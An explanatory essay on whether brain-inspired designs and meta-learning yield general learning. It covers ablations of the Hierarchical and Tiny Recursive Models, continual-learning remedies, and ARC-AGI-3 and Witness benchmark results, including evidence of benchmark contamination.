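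Language models can now search for such rules too. *AlphaEvolve*, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best ones. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve found learning algorithms for games with hidden information that beat the best existing algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had hardly compared the different approaches, so it is hard to tell which is most promising.

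### A missing component or a by-product?

If learning to learn is a separate component, engineers have to find it, and the brain is an obvious place to look. If it is a by-product of training on enough varied tasks, engineers mainly need better tasks.

Most of the evidence suggests that learning to learn is a by-product of training on varied problems. The coin network had ordinary memory cells and learned by ordinary gradient descent. If Ortega and colleagues had trained it on one coin, it would have memorised that coin's bias, so the variety of coins made the difference. Riopelle's monkeys learned to learn after practising on varied problems, but not after repeating a few. In Chan's experiment, whether the same transformer learned from its input depended on how the training data were arranged.

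Still, variety isn't enough without a suitable network. A network with no memory could never learn from earlier tosses, and Chan's recurrent networks failed on data that worked for transformers. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also suggest that the ability might belong to particular brain circuits because a circuit must receive information about recent actions and rewards and hold it for a while. So the idea that learning to learn depends on a particular component is partly right, but engineers already have components that do this job, and the transformer's came from work on translation.

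It is fair to say that the coin network only works out which familiar kind of task it is facing, since it has met coins of every bias before. The same is true of Harlow's monkeys, who had solved more than 200 problems of exactly the same kind before they became reliable. A defender of premise 4 who argues that this is not real learning to learn would therefore have to say the same of the monkeys. A better objection is that people seem to recognise far more kinds of task as familiar, which is a difference of range.

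### What limits the range

For an ideal learner, one can calculate how much the range of training tasks matters. Suppose a task made up a fraction P of the training tasks. The learner's predictions average over all the tasks it considers possible, so it gives any data at least P times the probability that someone who knew the task from the start would give. Measured in bits, its total extra loss is therefore at most

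log₂(1/P),

however long the task goes on. For a task that made up one in a thousand, this is about 10 bits, or roughly the cost of ten wasted coin tosses. For one in a million, it is about 20 bits. But for a task that training never covered, P is zero and there is no limit. Rare tasks are cheap for an ideal learner, and missing ones can be arbitrarily expensive.

That is a reason to train on as many kinds of task as possible, and the number of tasks does affect what real networks learn. In 2022 Louis Kirsch and colleagues made many tasks from pictures of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and labels. Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on thousands learned a procedure that also worked on new tasks.

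*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes experiments that go much further. Each task is a randomly generated computer program, and the networks train on its output. In theory this covers every pattern that a computer can produce, with simpler patterns counting as more likely. Any learner needs some such preference. Ortega and colleagues point out that the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 can continue with 29, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives those five numbers for t = 1 to 5. Nothing in the data makes 5 the right answer, so a learner that predicts 5 must already favor simpler patterns. In practice, long programs are so rare in training on random programs that a network will hardly ever encounter them.

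Training on artificial patterns can help a model learn from very different material. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a language model on grids of cells that changed according to hidden rules, with a new rule for each sequence, before training it on ordinary text. The model then learned from the text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. Training on the grids also helped more than extra training on ten times as much web text. This suggests that an ability to work out hidden rules can carry over from grids to language, though the model still had to learn language from the text.

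But variety helps only if it makes the training tasks more like the later ones. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared training that drew tasks at random with training that favoured variety. Variety improved the results on one collection of test tasks and worsened them on another. In both cases, the effect depended on whether variety produced more training tasks that resembled the test tasks.

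*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that a true method of learning to learn work even on new tasks from an entirely different field. It argues that existing methods still do poorly by that standard because they tend to pick up features of the field they trained in. It proposes to fix this with far larger and more varied collections of tasks. The same strategy worked for vision transformers, which replaced built-in assumptions with data. Training on so many tasks would take a lot of computation, since every task in the outer loop requires a whole inner loop of learning.

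Ortega and colleagues noted that engineers also have no rigorous way to work out what properties training tasks must have to produce a learner with a certain ability. Evolution produced learners without such a theory. The 2021 study that related Harlow's task to a memory test also treated evolution as an outermost loop, by breeding networks over many simple tasks until they could learn a new one from rewards alone. Nobody has a list of the enormous range of tasks that human ancestors faced over hundreds of millions of years.

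## Brain-inspired designs tested against ordinary ones

To test whether the biological part of a brain-inspired design improves performance, researchers use ablation, which means removing or replacing that part and measuring what changes. If brain-derived algorithms produce general learning, they should beat ordinary ones in at least some of these tests.

A fair test gives both designs the same training data, number of weights, computing budget and tuning effort. Matching the number of weights is not enough, because a network that passes its data through the same weights four times does about four times as much computation as one that does so once. The test also needs several runs from different random starting weights, and preferably more than one network, because a part that helps one may not help another. AlexNet's imitation of inhibition between neurons, for example, did not help a later,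 deeper network. If a part adds nothing in a fair test, that result applies only to the system and size tested, and the same idea might still help elsewhere.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network for solving puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues based its design on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work over longer timescales than sensory areas (*Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, 2025). They compared this difference with the brain's slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100), and added that feedback between areas lets the brain refine its first attempts.

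HRM has two modules, each a small transformer with its own state, which is a set of numbers that it keeps updating:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle), at every step,

slow state ← S(slow state, fast state), once every few steps.

The slow module is meant to plan while the fast one works out the details, and the model produces its answer from the slow module's state. The brain inspired this design, but Wang and colleagues say the modules do not correspond to particular brain rhythms.

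The two modules run inside an outer loop. After each round, the model produces an answer and, during training, adjusts its weights to reduce the error. It then starts another round from the states it has reached, up to 16 times.

HRM had only 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus and 74.5% of large mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, it scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the Sudokus and mazes. But HRM added both the paired modules and an adjustable number of rounds, so this comparison can't show which helped.

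Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent ways a network's activity varies:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Equal variation in ten directions gives a PR of 10, and variation in only one gives 1. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a PR of about 90 and the fast one about 30, a ratio of 3.0. The corresponding ratio in the mouse cortex is about 2.25. Before training, both modules were near 41, so the difference was learned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. There may also be a duller explanation: the slow state holds the answer, and the answers to 100 different Sudokus vary in a great many ways.

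### An ordinary transformer in HRM's place

In August 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC benchmarks, published its own tests of HRM. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize called the first score impressive for such a small model.

The foundation then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. With a single round of the loop, the two did equally well. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the gap.

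The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one round to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using more rounds in training. Training with up to 16 rounds raised the score by more than 15 points, even when the model used only one round to answer.

ARC Prize also found that HRM could attempt a puzzle only if it had trained on that puzzle's worked examples. Each puzzle had an identification code, which the model learned to associate with a rule during this training. When the foundation trained HRM only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when other puzzles were included. HRM is therefore weak evidence about general learning, whatever its modules contribute.

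### The Tiny Recursive Model

In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, went further and designed a model without appealing to biology. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network with at most 7 million weights for most tasks. It still has two states, but she interprets them as a draft answer and working notes. The network revises the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer.

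TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public puzzles. It also did better on mazes, with 85.3%, and much better on Sudoku. The TRM paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

The largest gain on Sudoku came from removing a training shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as biologically plausible. They thought the brain was unlikely to store a full record of its past activity in order to send errors back through it, so HRM sent errors back through only the last step of each module. The shortcut is mathematically justified if the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that they usually hadn't. Sending errors back through a whole cycle of updates to the notes and answer raised TRM's score from 56.5% to 87.4%.

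| Design | Hard Sudokus solved (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM | 87.4 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for errors | 56.5 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM with two separate networks | 82.4 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| TRM with a single state | 71.9 | Jolicoeur-Martineau |
| Single state, no averaging | 55.0 | Glass and colleagues |
| Single state, averaged at one speed | 81.9 | Glass and colleagues |
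| Single state, averaged at many speeds | 91.2 | Glass and colleagues |

The last three rows come from Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, and they rescue part of the original idea. Their network has one state, and each number s in it is a running average of the network's outputs o:

s ← (1 − a)s + a·o.

If a is 1, the number keeps only the latest output. After ten more steps, an output keeps about 21% of its original weight if a is 1/7, and about 81% if a is 1/49. Giving different parts of the state different speeds added 9 points over a single speed. Having the network read its answer only from the slower half of the state added about 4 more points. The design beat TRM with the same data, number of weights and computation, except on mazes, where there was no clear difference.

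Mixing fast and slow processing can therefore help, at least on Sudoku, but it doesn't require two modules. Engineers have also long used running averages of this kind, so the result doesn't show that anyone needed to study the brain to discover them.

Other tests also found that the separate modules do little. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), Tomaso Poggio, whose vision research Kurzweil had cited, and two colleagues removed the slow module and enlarged the fast one to compensate. The model did about as well. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate modules at equal size. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate ones did slightly better on Sudoku, and their arithmetic scores were nearly identical. The choice of which steps to send errors back through made a much bigger difference. Two settings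 that covered the same number of steps scored 18% and 71% on arithmetic problems unlike those in training.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a transformer with a single state, applied repeatedly, solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. Rodrigues and Kang also altered HRM's states to test what each did. The slow state held the developing solution on Sudoku, but on mazes the fast state held much of the route, and replacing it with the fast state from another maze made about half of the valid paths invalid. The labels "planner" and "worker" therefore describe the designers' intentions better than what the trained network does.

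### The same design applied to language

Puzzles may be a poor test of a design meant for general reasoning. Sapient has since built a language model with a billion weights on the same plan, with more favourable results. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the training as well as the design. Their model learned only from questions paired with answers, was scored only on the answers, and could read each question in both directions. They then tested these changes on both HRM and an ordinary transformer, using the same amount of computation.

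| | General knowledge, MMLU (%) | School mathematics, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, usual training | 40.6 | 48.4 |
| HRM, usual training | 43.7 | 66.2 |
| Transformer, new training | 53.2 | 75.1 |
| HRM, new training | 60.7 | 84.5 |

HRM's design helped in every comparison here, by 3 to 18 points. This is the best controlled evidence for the design, though it comes from the company that developed HRM. The new training, which has no particular connection with the brain, helped even more.

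Wang and colleagues also report that the model rivals open models that used 96 to 432 times as much computation. That comparison is less fair because the model's training data included mathematical solutions written by much larger models, and the total doesn't include the computation used to build those larger models.

An independent test had mixed results. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) trained language models of about 1.2 billion weights. A model with fast and slow modules reached a loss of 4.18, compared with 7.6 for one that repeated a single block. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 65 and 2,000 equally likely words, respectively. The gap is large enough that the single-block model may have failed to train, especially since repeated transformers worked well in Sapient's tests. With equal settings, the model with fast and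 slow modules did slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer, though it stored half as many weights.

TRM may also be harder to enlarge. Doubling its layers lowered its Sudoku score, and Sapient found that training became unstable at a billion weights. *Mela* (2026) brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience to address this problem. It is therefore still unclear whether two modules help large language models, even though they contribute little to solving puzzles.

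### CAPTCHAs and cortical columns

Some older programmes tried to copy more of the cortex's organisation. In 2017 Dileep George and colleagues at Vicarious, a Californian start-up, described the Recursive Cortical Network. It represents a letter as an outline and a surface, links neighbouring pieces of the outline to keep it continuous, and uses feedback to separate overlapping letters. The visual cortex seems to do something similar.

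After training on clean examples of single characters, the network solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out bots. A convolutional network solved 89.9%, but it needed a training set about 50,000 times as large. When the researchers widened the gaps between letters by 15%, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 38.4%.

This is an impressive gain in sample efficiency, but the two systems differed in nearly every respect. The Recursive Cortical Network began with strong assumptions about how outlines and surfaces make up a letter, and another program with the same assumptions might have done as well without any feedback modelled on the cortex. The advantage also did not extend to vision in general, although Vicarious had raised more than $100 million and had a reasonable chance to show that it could. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought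 most of the business in 2022.

Numenta, which the inventor Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, developed an algorithm for learning sequences based on the layers of the cortex. In 2016 Yuwei Cui and colleagues there used it to predict demand for New York taxis. It was about as accurate as a standard recurrent network and adapted faster when they altered the pattern in the data. Numenta later imitated the cortex's sparse activity, in which few neurons fire at once. In 2021 it reported that a sparse network for recognising spoken words ran about 100 times as fast as an ordinary one on specialised chips, but with similar accuracy, so the design improved speed rather than learning.

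The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta's research, is named after Hawkins's theory that the cortex contains thousands of small columns, each of which learns complete models of objects. In the project's software, Monty, a learning module moves a sensor over an object and records which features it finds and where. Several modules can then vote on what the object is. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It learned new objects without forgetting old ones and needed far less computation than a vision transformer.

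Monty stores each object separately, so learning a new one overwrites little. Its sensors also report their position in three dimensions. The ideal control would be an ordinary program that stores three-dimensional models and matches them to its sensor data. If Monty outperformed that program, more of its success could be attributed to the columns and voting.

### Spikes and wiring diagrams

Real neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, while the units of an ordinary network pass on numbers. Spiking networks imitate the pulses, and engineers usually train them with a version of backpropagation. Their accuracy generally matches that of ordinary networks at best, so their supporters emphasize energy savings, since a silent neuron needs little power. In 2024 Zhanglu Yan and colleagues in Singapore compared the energy use of the two kinds of network, including the energy needed to move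 data in and out of memory, which earlier comparisons had often ignored. They found that a spiking version of one common vision network, run over six time steps, saved energy on most chip designs only if more than 93% of its neurons were silent.

Copying a brain's wiring has had mixed results. In 2022 Fabrizio Damicelli and colleagues built networks from maps of the connections in human, macaque and marmoset brains and trained them on memory tasks. These networks did no better than randomly wired ones, and matched them only when the researchers left enough randomness in the connections.

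A design based on the fruit fly's sense of smell did better. In the fly, about 50 channels carry odour signals to some 2,000 cells, each of which samples about six channels. Only the most active 5% of cells keep firing, and they form a tag for the smell. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues used this scheme to search for similar images, changing one part of a standard method at a time. The fly's sparse connections gave the same accuracy with about a twentieth of the calculation. Using more cells and keeping only the most active made the search more accurate.

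This is probably the clearest success for a circuit copied from the brain, because the test isolates what each part contributes. But the standard method it beat also used random connections and learned nothing from the data, so the result provides little evidence about learning.

### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning is the strongest reason to look to the brain, because people do it better than ordinary networks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums involving the number one, then on sums involving two. The network forgot the first set as it learned the second. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the network uses the same weights for both tasks.

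An invented example with two weights, u and v, shows how learning a new task can damage performance on an old one. Suppose the error on the old task is 10u², and training has brought both weights to 0. The error on the new task is (u + v − 4)². Gradient descent on the new task changes both weights equally and stops at u = v = 2. This solves the new task but raises the error on the old one from 0 to 40. The network could have solved both tasks by keeping u at 0 and setting v to 4.

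One remedy imitates synaptic consolidation, in which the brain makes connections that matter for a skill harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017. It minimises

L(new task) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, F is large for u and zero for v, so training changes only v.

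The other main remedy is replay, which DeepMind's Atari program also used. Neuroscientists think that replay in the hippocampus helps the cortex absorb new memories without losing old ones. Engineers train a network on new examples mixed with stored old ones, or with imitations of them that a network generates.

Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared these remedies in 2019 by teaching networks handwritten digits two at a time. When the network was told which pair a digit came from, consolidation raised accuracy from 87.2% to 98.6%. When it had to choose among all ten digits, consolidation scored 20%, no better than no protection, because the network named only the last two digits it had learned. On this second test, replay with generated examples scored about 91%, and a network trained on all the digits together scored 98%.

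Simple baselines have outperformed many of the more elaborate methods. In 2020 Ameya Prabhu and colleagues at Oxford stored a limited sample of the data and trained a new network on it from scratch whenever they needed one. This beat most of the published methods they compared it with, although it wasn't designed to learn continually. In 2023 Prabhu's group gave each method the same limited amount of computation, and replaying randomly chosen examples worked best.

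Plain replay also works for language models. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues updated models with new text, mixing in a small share of the old text and adjusting the step size. The updated models performed about as well as models retrained from scratch on all the text. In 2025 Istabrak Abbes and colleagues found that replaying a little old text was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but replaying a lot was not. Replay is therefore the strongest example here of a useful idea that the brain also uses. But mixing old examples with new ones is obvious enough that engineers might well have tried it without knowing about the hippocampus.

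Some recent progress came from neither remedy. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that reinforcement learning made language models forget less than training on supplied answers did, apparently because it changes their behaviour less. In January 2026 the group got a similar benefit by using a model that was given a worked example to train a copy that was not. At Meta, Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large memory to a language model and updated only the entries most relevant to new facts. The model's score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights. Lin's team chose the entries with a statistical formula from document search, although the sparse updates are loosely reminiscent of the brain.

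### Funding and missing failures

Defenders of brain-inspired designs say these comparisons are premature because engineers have spent decades and enormous sums improving ordinary networks and the chips that run them. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available machines, not because it is better. Spiking networks are at a disadvantage here because graphics processors save little work when neurons are silent. Wang and colleagues add that training costs have kept most researchers from testing new designs.

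This is a fair reason not to dismiss the designs, but it isn't evidence that they would succeed with more money. It also applies less than it used to. Sapient trained its language model in 46 hours for about $1,500, and at that price many university groups could now afford a controlled test of the same size.

Critics reply that the published record probably makes brain-inspired designs look better than they are, because researchers seldom write up the ones that fail. Suppose 20 groups each try a useless idea, and each has a 5% chance of a good result by luck. The chance that at least one gets a good result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and that group is the most likely to publish. The same bias affects ordinary designs, and nobody knows how many failures of either kind are missing. Jolicoeur-Martineau listed the changes to TRM that hadn't worked, and it would help a good deal if this became normal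 practice.

Flapping Airplanes, a research company, wants to build models that learn from far less data. TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI* describes its approach as inspired by the brain but not constrained by it, and the company is considering replacing gradient descent. It raised $180 million in seed funding at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026).

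The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports its estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models. A rough calculation of the words each learns from supports this. A person who kept hearing words at the rate estimated for young American children would hear 40 to 140 million by age 20. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 trained on about 36 trillion words and pieces of words, roughly 260,000 to 900,000 times as many. As in the comparison with Whisper, people's other senses and evolved brains may explain part of the gap, so a better learning algorithm might not close all of it.

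## Learning a new task: machines compared with people

General learning includes learning skills that the learner's designers did not foresee. An obvious test is to give people and machines a task that is new to both and see which learns it faster. For years people won easily, which was some of the best evidence for premise 4, that learning to learn is what machines still lack. In 2026 machines caught up on the best-known such test. People still learn other skills, such as driving, with far less practice than machines, but researchers disagree about whether this is because people have a better learning algorithm or a better starting point.

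### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. An engineer can make a machine good at almost any single task by supplying enough practice data or building in enough knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of how well the machine learns. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty) / (priors + experience),

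where difficulty means how far the task departs from what the learner has practised. If two learners reach the same skill, the one that knew less at the start and practised less is the more intelligent.

The priors belong in the formula because they can greatly affect how fast a task is learned. If a game follows one of a million equally likely rules, and each well-chosen test eliminates half of those left, a player needs about 20 tests to find the rule, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Another player who uses the same procedure, but knows from experience that only eight of the rules are likely, needs three.

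Nobody can measure a person's knowledge and a language model's in the same units. Chollet's ARC benchmarks avoid this problem by using only knowledge that every player should have. The first two consist of puzzles with coloured grids. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. Models now do very well on both. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second.

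The foundation suspects that these scores reflect practice as well as learning on the spot. It keeps the test puzzles private, but they resemble the public ones, so a company can use a model to generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions. When the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think a grid of numbers, the model's output referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's training data must therefore have included ARC data, though this doesn't show how much that data helped.

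### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

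The ARC-AGI-3 designers allowed only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and bump into each other, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were different, they tested whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also ran up to a million random moves to make sure that nobody could beat any level after the first by luck. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 games.

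The scoring rewards economy. For each level that a machine solves, its score is

(human actions / machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human needed 10 actions and the machine 100, the machine scores (10/100)² = 1%. If the machine needed 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more. If each level counts in proportion to its number, a machine that matches the human on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 29%.

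Scores are measured against the second-best of ten first-time players, so the standard is high. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who solved every level with 1.44 times as many actions as the second-best player would get this score, since (1/1.44)² = 0.48. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, says people reliably score above 90%. That is hard to reconcile with the scoring method, although people can finish the games.

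The score covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts the machine's actions, but not how long the machine computes before each one or what it practised beforehand. A company that trained a model on thousands of similar games might raise the model's score without making it a better learner in Chollet's sense.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

Every leading model scored below 1% in March. The foundation then studied 160 runs by two models released in spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how they failed. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to turn the container the right way before pouring. The models also relied on strong priors, which speed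 up learning only if they fit the task. They misidentified unfamiliar games as Tetris, Pong and other classics. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves on a ball and paddle that didn't exist.

Scores rose quickly after that. Alberto lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model in September, or 99.9% when it could carry its reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the main results from the foundation's latest announcement, on 4 December.

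| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up (%) | Reasoning kept between moves (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | | The Decoder |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 | ARC Prize |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 | Faisal |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | | Faisal |

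The squared formula makes this progress look more sudden than it was. For a machine that solves every level, a score of 1.5% means taking about 8 times as many actions as the human, and 30.2% means taking 1.8 times as many. But the early models also left many levels unsolved, so the progress did not come only from using fewer actions.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning actions. If premise 4 means that machines can't learn an unfamiliar game in as few actions as people, it stopped being true in 2026, at least for turn-based games of this kind.

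Smaller systems also improved in the foundation's contests for programs that can work offline. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen finished second, 1.4 points behind, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. These teams built their systems for the contest, so their scores are weaker evidence of general learning than those of a general-purpose model.

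### What a fair test lets a machine remember

GPT-6.2 Astra's two December scores differ by almost 30 points, and the tests differed only in what the model could remember. In the standard set-up, a model can write notes to itself, but it loses the reasoning behind them. OpenAI complained in July that its models had to work out each game from scratch after every action. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves were deleted too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

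Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software designed for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, provided that companies report the settings and the cost. Different settings still make it hard to rank companies. But human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so the scores with memory seem fairer for comparing machines with people.

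Software designed for a particular game can raise a model's score on that game. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built it a special set-up, and 0% on a game that was new to it. The people who built the set-up had already done much of the learning needed for the first game.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next as continual learning. This is a much weaker achievement than learning throughout a career, because the model starts the next game without those lessons.

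### Evidence that some of the gains are narrow

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. It hasn't explained the model's improvement on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an outside check with Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre.

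Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. He added that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones.

A fuller study, *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), followed in September. It tested 18 models on 17 private games with 20 levels each. The player draws a path across a grid from start to goal, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. When a path breaks a rule, the game highlights the offending cells. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels, and GPT-6 Astra solved 23%.

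That result looks much worse than Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, partly because a run ends at the first level a model can't solve, so the model gets no credit for later levels either. On the first five levels, which mostly teach the rules, Astra scored 27.6 out of 100 under nearly the same squared formula. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a set-up that also kept its notes but not its full reasoning. The two tests use different games and different human players, so the scores can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that skill at ARC-AGI-3 only partly carries over.

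Ning and colleagues also used a second set of eight games to separate learning the rules from using them. They ran the same models with no help, with general advice, and with a written statement of the rules as long as the advice.

| | No help | General advice | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 played almost perfectly once it knew the rules, so its difficulty was discovering them, which is the ability premise 4 is about. The smaller Qwen model did badly whether or not it knew the rules. A low score on a new task can therefore have different causes, and counting only solved levels would not distinguish them.

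Running code changed the results substantially, as it had with the BabyVision puzzles. Opus 5's score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1 when it could write and run programs. The score fell to 4.4 when the researchers counted only levels for which the model had worked out the winning moves without code. The model was doing most of the solving by running programs, which often searched through possible paths. That is a good way to solve puzzles, but people playing by hand can't do it.

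However, training on one kind of game can help a model with other tasks. Ning and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen model on 22 games with different rules from those in the test. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it gained an average of 4.1 points on four other tests of finding hidden rules, which included deciphering codes. These gains are small, but they suggest that even if companies did train on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, their models may have learned something more general.

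### Eighteen years of experience and thirty hours at the wheel

A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while companies spend years training their cars on billions of miles of real and simulated driving. Comparing these figures directly is unfair, because the teenager has already spent 18 years learning to see, move and guess what other people will do.

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who considers the neocortex a fairly uniform learner, accepts this but proposes a fairer comparison. In it, a machine spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with very little instruction. Byrnes says that no known general algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If such an algorithm existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have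 done. He concludes that the brain can do something that no existing algorithm can, even with equal experience.

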